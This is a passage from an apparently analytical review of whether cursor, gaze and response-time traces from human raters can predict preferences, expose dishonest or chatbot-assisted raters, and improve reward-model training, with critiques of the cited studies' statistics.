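Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tried to predict the choice itself, in conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use. Paid online workers picked a topic that interested them and asked at least three questions about it. For part of the study, they saw two models' answers side by side and said which they preferred. About ten times a second, the website logged the cursor's position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking.

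From these logs the researchers calculated how long each worker spent on each answer, how far down they got, and similar measures. They fed them, along with the lengths of the question and answers, into a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. On the 695 side-by-side comparisons, it predicted preferences as follows:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers (a language model) | 55% |
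| Lengths and all mouse and gaze measures | 61% |
| The 50 most useful measures | 64% |
| The same, without gaze | 63% |
| The same, without the mouse | 61% |

The text helped little because the answers came from good models and rarely contained obvious errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the answers without special training, matched the workers' preferences only 53% of the time.

The headline improvement from 55% to 64% is probably too large. Chang and colleagues tested each model on comparisons held back from its training, but they had already chosen the 50 most useful measures using all 695 comparisons, including the ones they later tested on. Some measures will have been chosen because they fit those comparisons by chance. The 61% from all the measures is fairer because it avoids this problem.

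The sample is also small. Even if the 695 comparisons were independent, each accuracy would have a margin of error of nearly four points, so the data are compatible with a true improvement of one or two points. The comparisons weren't independent, since 27 workers did 80% of the tasks. The paper doesn't mention keeping each worker's comparisons together when holding out data, so the model may have learned the habits of particular workers. Adding the identities of the most active workers as an input didn't improve the model's predictions, which is somewhat reassuring.

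Much of what the mouse data added may come from scrolling. With short answers, the cursor's position was only weakly related to where people were looking, and the model relied more on gaze. Long answers didn't fit in their boxes, so workers had to put the cursor inside a box to scroll it, and the cursor then followed their reading closely. The mouse measures may therefore record little more than which answer a worker scrolled further down. The signal could disappear if both answers fit on the screen or scroll together.

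Some measures also covered the whole session, including the time when workers were marking their preference, so part of the prediction might come from the act of answering. A similar problem is clearer in the image study. The last place people looked predicted their choice with 76% accuracy on its own, because people look at what they are about to select. Without it, the other gaze measures had 68% accuracy.

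The traces were much worse at predicting workers' ratings of answer quality. When workers scored single answers from 1 to 5, the model explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. Chang and colleagues point out that workers rarely gave different scores within a session, which left little variation to explain.

The researchers also trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and had GPT-4.1 mini score the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions that used mouse data but not gaze data raised scores by 0.35 on average. Using all 50 measures raised them by only 0.19, although it predicted the workers' choices slightly better, so the measures that best predict choices may not be the ones that most improve a model. Training on the workers' actual choices raised scores by 0.11, but that figure isn't directly comparable because the researchers used a different training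 method.

The study contains one small test of traces as a measure of effort. Each worker had to write a summary of the conversation. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below the researchers' thresholds for how much of their gaze was on the answers or how much text they had viewed. After reading the summaries, the researchers removed 24 workers. Many of the workers below the thresholds seem to have written acceptable summaries, so a developer who relied on the thresholds alone would have discarded much honest work.

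### Predicting a choice and judging whether it was good

People tend to spend more time on the answer they prefer and read more of it. In the image study, they looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13. This difference helps predict the choice, but a rater who prefers the worse answer would show it too. It is also unclear whether people look longer at an option because they prefer it or prefer it because they looked longer. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite research in which looking longer at an option made people more likely to choose it. Someone who stopped reading answer B early may have stopped because it was bad, or may have rejected it because they never reached the good part.

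How accurately a model predicts a rater's choices is little evidence of how good those choices are. Suppose a rater picks the better answer 70% of the time, and a model that sees only the rater's trace correctly predicts the rater's choice 64% of the time.

If the model predicts the rater's choices equally well whether the rater is right or wrong, its predictions provide no evidence about the quality of those choices. The rater is right 70% of the time whether or not the model's prediction matches the choice. The model predicts 64% of choices correctly, so replacing the rater's choices with its predictions would lower accuracy from 70% to $0.64\times0.70+0.36\times0.30 = 56\%$.

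Now suppose the model predicts 70% of the rater's right choices but only 50% of the wrong ones. Its overall accuracy is still $0.70\times0.70+0.30\times0.50=64\%$. But the rater is right 77% of the time when the prediction matches the choice and 58% when it doesn't. A mismatch would then be a good reason to ask for a second opinion.

Published accuracy figures can't distinguish these two cases, since both give 64%. A researcher would need to know which choices were right, and neither the image study nor the study by Chang and colleagues recorded that. The same objection applies to agreement and stated confidence.

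Whether or not they help with prediction, reading traces have the advantage of recording where in the text the rater went. Suppose a developer plants a false claim in the last paragraph of an answer, and a rater approves the answer without ever unblurring that paragraph. The rater can't have checked the claim, no matter how long they took. The evidence is weaker on a page without blurring, because people can read text that their cursor never touches, but scroll position can still show that a paragraph never appeared on the screen. None of these records can show that a rater did check a claim, since a rater may pass the cursor over every word of a false claim and not notice that it is false.

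## Can process traces show that a rater is lying?

Raters can be dishonest in several ways. They may claim to be nurses or to live in Kenya because the job requires it, leave an answer on the screen unread and then judge it as if they had read it, or submit a chatbot's explanation as their own. They may also give a label they don't believe, for example to harm a rival of their employer. Careless raters can produce equally bad labels without trying to mislead anyone.

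Most lie-detection research concerns people who know the true answer to a question and give a false one. This fits a rater who thinks answer A is better but picks B, though it fits other kinds of dishonesty less well. A rater who falsely claims to be a nurse may lie only once, when signing up, and then label sincerely, and one who judges an answer without reading it has no opinion of it to hide.

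### Does lying take longer?

*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) sets out the usual theory that a question automatically brings the true answer to mind. On this theory, a liar has to keep the truth in mind while working out a false answer, hold back the true one, and switch between lying and telling the truth if only some answers are lies. This may take time and may also affect movement. In one experiment the paper cites, people answered by moving a Nintendo Wii controller, and when they lied, their arms first strayed towards the truthful answer.

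A dishonest rater might not experience this conflict. Someone who has decided in advance to reject everything from a rival firm doesn't need to work out which answer is better, so their dishonest labels may be faster than their honest ones.

Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 114 computer experiments, with 3,307 participants, that compared each person's lies with their own truthful answers. In the studies that gave times, lies took 115 milliseconds longer on average. The standardised effect (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of people's differences) was 1.26, or 1.05 after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. If the differences are normally distributed, an effect of 1.05 means that about 85% of people are slower when they lie.

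The effect is this large only because each person serves as their own comparison. People who are slow to tell the truth are also slow to lie, with a correlation of about 0.88 between the two times in most types of test. If we compare one person's lies with another person's truthful answers, the effect shrinks to

$$d_{\text{between people}} = d\sqrt{2(1-r)} = 1.05\sqrt{2(1-0.88)} \approx 0.51.$$

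A randomly chosen liar would then be slower than a randomly chosen truthful person only about 64% of the time. A developer who doesn't know which of a rater's labels are sincere has no honest baseline for that rater, so can make only this weaker comparison between people.

The experiments were also well suited to measuring small delays. Each person gave at least 20 false and 20 truthful answers, usually after being told to answer as quickly as possible. Two earlier reviews of lies told in interviews found effects of only 0.02 and 0.13. Small delays are even harder to measure when raters judge long AI outputs, since 115 milliseconds is about a third of the time that de Langis and colleagues' raters spent on a single word.

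The effect was smaller, though still large, when experimenters urged people to lie convincingly. It almost vanished when they explained how the test worked or how to beat it, for example by slowing down truthful answers. The average effect in 17 such studies was 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nine of them used a test that presents truths and lies in separate blocks, which probably makes faking easier, so other tests may be somewhat harder to beat.

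In a later review, *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying*, Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues combined 21 studies with 792 participants and again found that lies were slower than truths. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) asked people to name the colour of a square or lie about it. Lying slowed people more when the experimenters told them to lie than when they chose to. Dishonest raters choose to lie, so most experiments probably overstate how much lying slows them.

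The effect reversed in a more realistic setting. In *Jumping the gun* (Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger, 2017), a security officer in a virtual airport asked people yes-or-no questions about their belongings. Liars answered faster on the questions they lied about, while a control group that always told the truth answered all the questions equally fast. However, *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* reports that delays reliably indicated deception in an interview-like task with yes-or-no answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a liar will be slower.

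### Cursor tests for false identities and faked depression

A cursor record might reveal a lie even when the total time doesn't. *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and mouse dynamics* (Monaro, Gamberini and Sartori, 2017) tested this on 40 people in Padua. Half memorised a false identity card and answered 32 yes-or-no questions as if it were their own. The others answered truthfully about themselves. Some questions were about details on the card, such as the date of birth. Others were about facts that follow from those details, such as the star sign, which truthful people usually know but liars have to work out.

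The researchers trained four types of statistical model to distinguish liars from truthful people using the number of wrong answers and three measures of cursor movement. They tested the models first by cross-validation, in which each person is classified by a model fitted to other people, and then on 20 new people.

| Information used | Accuracy, cross-validation | Accuracy, new people |
|---|---|---|
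| Wrong answers and cursor measures | 90–95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers alone | 78–85% | 95–100% |
| Cursor measures alone | 70–78% | 65–70% |
| Both, rehearsed questions only | 65–68% | 50–55% |

Most of the models' accuracy came from wrong answers, which liars gave to 34% of the unrehearsed questions and truthful people gave to 2%. On rehearsed questions, the models classified new people at close to chance. The test was therefore largely a test of knowledge, which a developer could run without tracking the cursor. The developer could ask a rater who claims to be a nurse questions that any nurse can answer at once, although a rater with a chatbot open might answer them too.

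Monaro, Toncini and colleagues (2018), in *The Detection of Malingering*, applied a similar method to depression. Twenty healthy people pretended to have severe depression, as if to win compensation from an insurer. Another 20 healthy people and 20 patients with depression answered truthfully. The best models classified 26 of 27 new people (96%) correctly.

Again, the content of the answers contributed a great deal. Four of the six measures in the main models were counts of reported symptoms, and the other two were cursor timings. The liars reported more symptoms than the patients, including very unusual ones. When the researchers compared only liars and patients, the comparison an insurer needs, accuracy was 80–88% in cross-validation and 89–94% on 18 new people.

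The patients were also by far the slowest group, averaging 6.6 seconds per question, while the liars and the healthy truthful people both averaged 4.0. A rule that treated slow answers as a sign of lying would have misclassified the patients as liars. The models did better because they were trained on this sample, in which slowness pointed to depression, but a developer does not have a comparison group for every condition that might slow a rater.

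The 2018 paper describes the method as almost impossible to deceive, and two of its authors repeat the claim in an editorial, *Deception in Court* (Scarpazza and Sartori, 2020). They argue that nobody can control so many features of a movement at once, or know which ones the model uses. They showed that models with other sets of measures also worked, but those sets still included symptom counts. They didn't test people who knew how the method worked. Some evidence already contradicts a similar claim about gaze. In *Looking to Deceive*, a study of 75 people, Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues (2026) report that deliberate control of gaze weakened an eye-movement test for concealed knowledge.

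### When the cursor only records the answer

Job applicants may make themselves look better on a personality test, which psychologists call faking good. A rater who gives the labels they think an employer wants is doing something similar. Mazza, Monaro and colleagues (*Use of mouse-tracking software to detect faking-good behavior on personality questionnaires*, 2020) had 120 young women answer the same questions twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job they wanted. The researchers later tested their models on another 120 people, half of them men. Using one scale of 15 items designed to catch implausible claims of virtue, the models correctly classified 79–82% of this second group's tests as honest or faked.

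The shape of the cursor's path contributed almost nothing. On the first group's data for that scale, rankings based on path shape placed a faked test above an honest one 53–54% of the time, compared with 62% for response time and 82% for sideways cursor speed. The score on the scale itself also gave 82%.

That match is suspicious, because the "true" and "false" buttons were in opposite corners of the screen. The software divides each movement into 100 equal steps in time. If $x_n$ is the cursor's horizontal position after step $n$, and movement to the left counts as negative, the average sideways speed is

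$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100}(x_n-x_{n-1}) = \frac{x_{100}-x_0}{100}.$$

The intermediate positions cancel out, so this "speed" depends only on where the cursor started and finished. It may therefore reflect only which button a person clicked, not how they moved.

A follow-up study, *Detecting faking-good response style in personality questionnaires with four choice alternatives* (Monaro, Mazza and colleagues, 2021), strengthens this suspicion. The researchers tested 120 people on two scales. Response time and the other timing measures identified faked tests with 76–83% accuracy on one scale but only 55–57% on the other. The researchers suggest that the second scale's many negative sentences slowed everyone down, which hid the difference between honest and faked responses.

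On the first scale, the average speeds of fakers and honest people had opposite signs. This means that the two groups moved the cursor in opposite directions on average, though the paper interprets it as slower movement by fakers. If the flattering answer was usually "false" on the first scale but sometimes "true" and sometimes "false" on the second, the directions would cancel out only on the second. This explanation fits the researchers' own reanalysis, in which the difference in vertical speed between the two groups depended strongly on whether an item contained a negation. If the explanation is right, much of the apparent success of the cursor measures came from the answers themselves, which a developer already has.

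### Why accuracy would be lower with real raters

In all four cursor studies, the researchers told people to lie and chose the topics. People lied in a single session and risked nothing if caught. Real raters choose when to lie, can practise for months and may lose their income if caught. Practice alone could make their lies much harder to detect, since the identity test worked poorly on rehearsed questions.

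The samples were also small. The identity models' 95% accuracy on new people means 19 out of 20, which is consistent with a true accuracy as low as 75%. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* criticises a lie-detection system for remote job interviews whose high reported accuracy came from an even smaller sample of four participants. They had described images falsely on request, so the system may have learned to recognise people following an instruction.

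Honest raters at work are more varied than honest volunteers in a laboratory. They may be tired, work in a second language or use a trackpad. Some have conditions that affect their movements. *Remote Assessment of Parkinson Disease Using Deep Learning on Structured Mouse-Trace Data* describes models designed to recognise Parkinson's disease from cursor traces. An unusual cursor path can therefore have a medical cause that the rater may not want to disclose.

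Testing the method on real lies requires knowing who lied, which is hard to find out. Only four of the 114 experiments in Suchotzki and colleagues' main analysis involved clinical or forensic groups. The teams that built the cursor models ran the tests on new people themselves, again using volunteers who lied on request. Research on other signs of lying is also unsettled. *Cry me a river*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records a mixed outcome for a 2025 attempt to reproduce findings on behaviour during high-stakes lies.

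Some researchers have used cursor measures outside lie-detection experiments. *Do privacy assurances work* describes a study in which hidden software tracked the cursor while people answered a health questionnaire on topics such as drug use and weight. The researchers treated longer times and less direct paths as signs of lying. But someone who hesitates over a question about how much they drink may be trying to remember, or may be embarrassed and still tell the truth.

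### Why most accusations could be wrong

Even a detector that kept its laboratory accuracy would falsely accuse many raters if few were dishonest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters are dishonest, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of each group. It would flag 45 dishonest raters and 95 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
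| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags are correct, so about two in three are wrong. In general, if $b$ is the share of raters who are dishonest, $s$ the share of dishonest raters the detector catches and $q$ the share of honest raters it wrongly flags, then

$$P(\text{dishonest} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{sb}{sb+q(1-b)}.$$

In most of the laboratory studies, about half the tests to classify were dishonest. At that rate ($b=0.5$), 90% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The identity models were roughly 70% accurate on new people when they used only cursor data. If the detector classified only 70% of honest raters and 70% of dishonest raters correctly, and 5% of raters were dishonest, only one flag in nine would be correct.

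Reducing false alarms helps most. In the example, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 4.7% of honest raters if half the flags are to be correct, and no more than about 0.5% if nine in ten are. Flags for rapid guessing can be much more reliable because an extremely short time has far fewer innocent explanations than a slow answer or a curved path.

Testing the flagged raters again would raise the share of correct flags from 32% to 81%, but only if the second test's mistakes were unrelated to the first's. An honest rater with a tremor is likely to fail a cursor test both times. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as questions about the rater's claimed expertise.

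### Answers written by a chatbot

A developer may ask raters to explain their choices or write better answers themselves. If a rater submits a chatbot's text, the developer pays for human judgment but gets another model's output. In this case, a trace can record part of the copying itself. The rating page can log when a rater pastes text and how long the text is, and tools such as the one by Dang and colleagues also log switches between browser tabs.

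Suppose a rater copies both answers from the page, spends 20 seconds in another tab, and then pastes in 80 words of explanation. The log shows that the rater didn't type the explanation into the box, but not who wrote it. The rater may have drafted it in a word processor, or written it in another language and used a translator. The copying makes it more likely that a chatbot wrote the explanation, but the rater could also have copied the answers to compare them in a larger window.

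A rater can avoid the paste record by retyping the chatbot's text. People composing their own text often pause, delete words and revise earlier sentences, while someone copying from another screen may type more steadily. But a person copying their own handwritten notes would also type steadily, and dictation software can insert whole phrases at once, so typing rhythm is weaker evidence than a paste. Software that operates the page for the rater may also imitate human typing.

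If the rater only has to click on A or B, there is no text to examine. The rater can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot on a phone which answer is better, and click on its choice. The page would record only an ordinary delay and a click.

How far a developer can trust a flag again depends on how common chatbot use is. The share of answers that a rule flags isn't a good estimate of this, because it includes false alarms and leaves out the cases the rule misses. If $f$ is the share flagged, and $s$ and $q$ are the rule's rates of correct detection and false alarms, the estimated share of chatbot answers is

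$$\frac{f-q}{s-q}.$$

If a rule flags 14% of answers, catches 80% of those written by chatbots and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the estimated share written by chatbots is 12%. About 31% of the flags would then be false. If many raters retype chatbot text and the rule catches only 40% of chatbot answers, the same 14% would mean that chatbots wrote about 26% of the answers. A developer could measure the catch rate and the false-flag rate by asking one group of paid testers to use a chatbot and another to write unaided. But a rule that works on testers may miss raters who are trying to hide their chatbot use, which they can easily do by retyping.

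Even proof that a chatbot wrote the text wouldn't show that the rater meant to deceive. The instructions may have allowed writing aids, or left it unclear whether correcting grammar with a chatbot counted as using one. A developer would need to know what the rules said and whether the rater had seen them, and could ask the rater to explain the submission. A slow answer or a bent cursor path is weaker evidence, because it doesn't establish that the rater did anything wrong.

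## Does weighting human feedback by response time improve AI training?

A developer could also keep every judgment and use its response time to estimate preference strength. The reward model might then need fewer judgments or follow raters' preferences more closely. Such methods work well in simulations and give modest gains on real choices about food and money. But when Kaufmann and colleagues trained a reward model using response times from people rating AI answers, it scored worse on a standard benchmark than one trained on choices alone.

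### Dividing choices by times

The method in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* relies on the drift-diffusion formulas. If a choice of answer A counts as $+1$ and a choice of B as $-1$, the average choice is $\tanh(av)$, where $v$ is the drift and $a$ the boundary. Dividing it by the mean decision time gives

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean decision time}} = \frac{v}{a}.$$

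The method has three steps:

1. Collect several answers to the same pair, and average the choices and the decision times.
2. Divide the average choice by the average time.
3. Describe each pair by the differences between its options, such as price or length, and use linear regression to find how much each difference matters.

Suppose a rater picks A over B in 9 of 10 answers, taking 0.8 time units on average, and picks C over D equally often but takes 1.6. The average choice is 0.8 in both cases, and dividing it by the average time gives ratios of 1 and 0.5. These ratios suggest that the preference for A over B is twice as strong as the preference for C over D. The unknown boundary scales all of one rater's ratios equally, so it doesn't affect this comparison, but it would affect comparisons between raters who differ in caution.

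Response times help most when preferences are strong. For a single pair, the information in a choice alone is proportional to the variance of the choices. With response times, the information is proportional to the mean decision time, which falls much more slowly than the variance as preferences strengthen. The table shows how many judgments a developer would need without response times for each judgment needed with them, if the boundary is 1 and the model is exactly right.

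| Drift | Picks the better answer | Judgments needed without times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 34 |

Preference data for chatbots seem to fall mostly near the top of this table. Anthropic's labelers agreed 63% of the time and OpenAI's 76%. If all pairs were equally hard and all raters had the same tastes, each rater would have picked the better answer about 76% of the time at Anthropic and 86% at OpenAI. Using response times would then reduce the number of judgments needed by about 18% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI. In a mixed dataset, response times would save more judgments on the easy pairs, but developers may need less precision there.

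The paper applies the method to finding a person's favourite option in a limited time. An algorithm presents pairs of options, estimates the person's preferences, drops the least promising options and repeats until one is left. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, and used the results to simulate the algorithm. Using response times consistently reduced the number of wrong final picks. Concentrating on close pairs, where choices alone are most informative, worked less well, partly because people take longer to answer them.

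Leaving non-decision time in the response times made little difference in these simulations. That is encouraging for quick choices but not for long texts, where reading can take up most of the response time. The paper also warns that times from crowdsourced workers may be unreliable because their attention varies.

### When each pair has only one judgment

Most preference datasets contain too few judgments per pair to calculate a useful average. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid this problem by predicting the mean decision time for each pair from the rest of the data. Their method trains the reward model in two stages:

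1. Train a rough reward model, $\tilde r$, on the choices alone, and estimate the mean decision time $\hat t$ for each pair. A separate model can estimate the times, or the developer can calculate them from $\tilde r$ with the drift-diffusion formula.
2. Train the final reward model, $r$, by minimising the average of

$$\left(z - (T-\hat t)\,\tilde r - r\,\hat t\right)^2,$$

where $z$ is the choice, $+1$ or $-1$, $T$ is the actual decision time, and $r$ and $\tilde r$ are the models' estimates of the difference in value between the two options.

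The middle term makes the method tolerate errors in $\hat t$. Without it, training would push $r\hat t$ towards the average choice, so an estimated time that was 20% too high would make the reward difference 17% too low. With it, the remaining error is

$$r - r_{\text{true}} = (\tilde r - r_{\text{true}})\,\frac{\hat t - t_{\text{true}}}{\hat t}.$$

This multiplies the error in the rough reward model by the error in the time. If the rough estimate is 10% too low and the time is 20% too high, the final estimate is less than 2% too low. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

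Sawarni and colleagues prove that as reward differences grow, error increases exponentially for the method that uses only choices, but only polynomially for the method that also uses response times. At a boundary of 1, raising the drift from 2 to 3 makes a choice about seven times less informative on its own, but only about 1.5 times less informative when combined with its response time. For linear reward models, both methods' errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of judgments $n$ grows.

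All the response times in their experiments were simulated. Even the most realistic experiment, which used images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, simulated the choices too. The researchers treated the scores of an existing model, PickScore, as the true preferences, and generated both choices and times from the drift-diffusion model. Their method recovered the scores more accurately than training on choices alone. This shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the experiments don't show whether real raters' times would satisfy them.

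One of those assumptions is that every rater has the same preferences, apart from any differences that the input data describe.

### When anonymous raters disagree

Echenique and colleagues allow raters to have different preferences, and aim to estimate the average preference even if each rater is anonymous and judges only one pair. Choices alone aren't enough to do this. In the earlier example, 70% of raters prefer X by 1 point and 30% prefer Y by 4, so Y is ahead on average. If those gaps are drifts and the boundary is 1, raters choose X 62% of the time, as they would if every rater had a drift of 0.24 towards X. A standard reward model can't distinguish these two populations, no matter how many choices it is trained on.

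Response times can distinguish them. The proposed estimate of the average drift is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,w(t_i),$$

where $z_i$ is rater $i$'s choice, $+1$ or $-1$, and $w(t_i)$ is a weight that depends on the decision time. For a boundary $b$, the weight is

$$w(t) = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{c_k^2}{t}-1\right)e^{-c_k^2/2t}}{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(-1)^k c_k\,e^{-c_k^2/2t}}, \qquad c_k=(2k+1)b.$$

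For quick answers this is close to $b/t-1/b$. With a boundary of 1, some values are:

| Decision time | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

With these weights, $z\,w(t)$ averages exactly $v$ for a rater with drift $v$, so its average over all raters is the mean drift. Echenique and colleagues prove that no other smooth weight does this for every mix of preferences. To handle many pairs, they use $z\,w(t)$ as the outcome in a linear regression, much as the ratio method does.

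The weights also make the estimate sensitive to very fast answers. A rater with no preference takes 1 time unit on average at this boundary, so someone who clicks after a tenth of that time gets a weight of 9. If these clicks are random, they cancel out on average but still add noise. When no rater has a preference, replacing 1% of judgments with such clicks would increase the variance of the estimate by about a quarter. A developer would need to remove rapid guesses before applying the weights.

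A more serious problem is that the method assumes all raters have the same boundary. Suppose half the raters have a drift of 0.5 towards X and a boundary of 1, and the other half have a drift of 0.5 towards Y and a boundary of 0.5. The true average drift is zero. If the developer uses weights for a boundary of 1, the method treats the less cautious half's faster answers as evidence of stronger preference. It estimates their drift as about 1.6 towards Y, and the average as about 0.5 towards Y.

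The developer also has to estimate the shared boundary. In 2025, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan had developed a method that assumed the boundary was known. The 2026 paper estimates it from the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is a large number. Only very quick answers contribute much to this average, and they are rarer when the boundary is high. A basic estimate is

$$\hat b = -\frac{\ln\left(\text{average of } e^{-\lambda t}\right)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}},$$

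and the paper improves on it by comparing the averages at $\lambda$ and $4\lambda$.

Any reading time left in the data would badly distort this estimate. With the paper's settings for 5,000 judgments, adding one time unit of reading to every answer would raise the improved estimate by more than 10, even if the true boundary were 1. The paper discusses adjustments for non-decision time and for differences in caution, but because the method is so sensitive, it would need accurate reading times for each rater and text.

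Echenique and colleagues ran a test on real data, using 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of 1 to 365 days. They first estimated the weights each person gave to money and delay, and averaged them across people. They then hid who had made each choice and tried to recover that average from samples of up to 5,000 choices.

The measure of success was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have exactly the same proportions. The response-time method reached about 0.998, while the choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The angle between the estimated and target weights fell from about 6.5 degrees to about 3.6. This is a real improvement, but the problem had only two weights to estimate, and the choice-only method was already close.

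The target is also questionable, because the researchers calculated it from each person's choices without using response times. Choices reveal only the product of drift and boundary, so this average gives more weight to cautious people. If caution varied much between participants, an estimate closer to the target wouldn't necessarily be closer to their true average preference.

### Predicting a new person's choices

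Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, want a reward model to adapt to a new person without retraining. They give a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, a few of the person's past choices and have it predict the next one. They prove that choices alone are not enough, even with unlimited examples, but that adding response times solves the problem. However, the proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer that combines the examples in a fixed, linear way, so a more flexible model might not need response times.

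Their experiment used real response times from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would get one food from the chosen pair at random. With 16 examples from a person who wasn't in the training data, GPT-2, a small language model, predicted 70.5% of choices correctly with response times and 63.1% without them. For people like those in the training data, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.0% with response times.

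In simulations, using response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% on unfamiliar types of people, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% on familiar types. Response times may therefore be more useful for adapting to new users than for describing a stable group of raters. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

### Using only the order of response times

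ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, makes weaker assumptions. It doesn't need a formula linking time to preference strength. It only assumes that, among similar judgments, a faster answer tends to indicate a stronger preference. The method works as follows:

1. Sort the judgments into groups in which times are comparable, such as judgments by one rater on texts of similar length.
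2. Rank the judgments in each group from fastest to slowest.
3. Add an artificial item with a score of 0 at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model so that the score gaps between chosen and rejected answers follow the ranking.

The artificial item keeps the gaps positive, so the chosen answer should always score higher than the rejected one. For a group of two, with a gap of $s_1$ for the faster judgment and $s_2$ for the slower one, the model gives the observed ranking a probability of

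$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

This probability is 0.49 if the gaps are 2 for the faster judgment and 1 for the slower, and 0.22 if they are reversed. Training raises the probability, so it pushes the model to give faster judgments larger gaps. For a group with only one judgment, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry one, so a developer can mix timed and untimed judgments.

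Using only the order of response times also limits the damage from interruptions. If a rater leaves a page open overnight, the judgment goes to the bottom of its group, but the number of hours has no effect.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated raters with different speeds. In each of 100 runs per condition, the reward model learned from 50 judgments. ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61–83% of the data. The table shows how often each method predicted new choices correctly after training on all 50 judgments. One simulation used the drift-diffusion model to generate both choices and times, and the other used a Bradley-Terry model for choices and a separate formula for times.

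| Method | Drift-diffusion data | Bradley-Terry data |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| ResponseRank, times compared within raters | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| ResponseRank, times compared across raters | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| ResponseRank, times shuffled | 67.2% | 67.3% |
| Preference strength calculated from times by a formula | 71.4% | 64.8% |

Comparing response times across raters gave lower accuracy than ignoring the times. The formula in the last row had generated the times in the Bradley-Terry data, but it did not account for differences in speed between raters, and accuracy fell by 12 points. When the researchers removed those differences, the formula raised accuracy from 76.0% to 81.8%. The simulated raters differed enormously in speed, which probably exaggerates the harm, but a developer can't assume that adding response times is harmless.

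ResponseRank gained only 1.4 points on the drift-diffusion data, even when it compared response times correctly. Those times were a noisier measure of preference strength than those in the other simulation, and real response times could be noisier still.

### A test with real raters and AI answers

Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, which contains 10,461 pairs of AI answers with four ratings each, from a pool of 227 raters. To imitate ordinary preference data, they trained on one randomly chosen rating per pair. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, as the reward model and repeated the experiment 30 times with different training and test sets.

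For the response-time version, they compared judgments in pairs, with both judgments in a pair made by the same rater on texts of similar length. They used pairs because noisy rankings do more harm in larger groups. They also tried ranking the judgments at random, by whether the rater had called the preference slight or clear, and by how much the four raters agreed. The main test was RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with how useful a reward model is in later training.

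| Information used to rank the judgments | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry model) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Strength stated by the rater | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random and scored 5.4 points lower than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Ranking by agreement raised the score by 3.0 points and matched the Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. ResponseRank can therefore improve a reward model when it has a good measure of preference strength, but response time wasn't one in this dataset.

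On test pairs from MultiPref itself, the response-time version predicted 72.4% of the majority's preferences, compared with 70.9% for the Bradley-Terry model. But the random order reached 72.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from the training method rather than the times. The Bradley-Terry model reached 74.2% when it went through the training data twice instead of three times, probably because the third pass made it fit the training examples too closely. A developer who compared the response-time version only with the Bradley-Terry model could therefore easily conclude that the times had helped.

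Measuring agreement costs more than measuring response time because it requires paying for four ratings per pair instead of one. In the comparison, the agreement version also used information from all four raters, while the Bradley-Terry model used only one rating per pair. But giving the Bradley-Terry model the agreement scores as target probabilities raised its benchmark score by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. Asking raters to state the strength of their preference is cheaper, but the resulting gain of 0.6 points could also be chance.

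### How much of the evidence comes from real decisions?

The positive results come from simulations or from much simpler choices than those in MultiPref. The food and money choices described below probably took seconds, like the ones Konovalov and Krajbich analysed. A MultiPref rater had to read two answers and fill in a form, which probably took minutes.

| Study | Task | Response times | Likely length of a decision | Did times help? |
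|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* | Finding a person's favourite option | Simulations based on models fitted to real times | Seconds | Yes |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Preferences between images | Simulated | No human decisions | Yes |
| Echenique and colleagues | Money now or later | Real | Seconds | Yes, slightly |
| Sun and colleagues | Gambles on foods | Real | Seconds | Yes |
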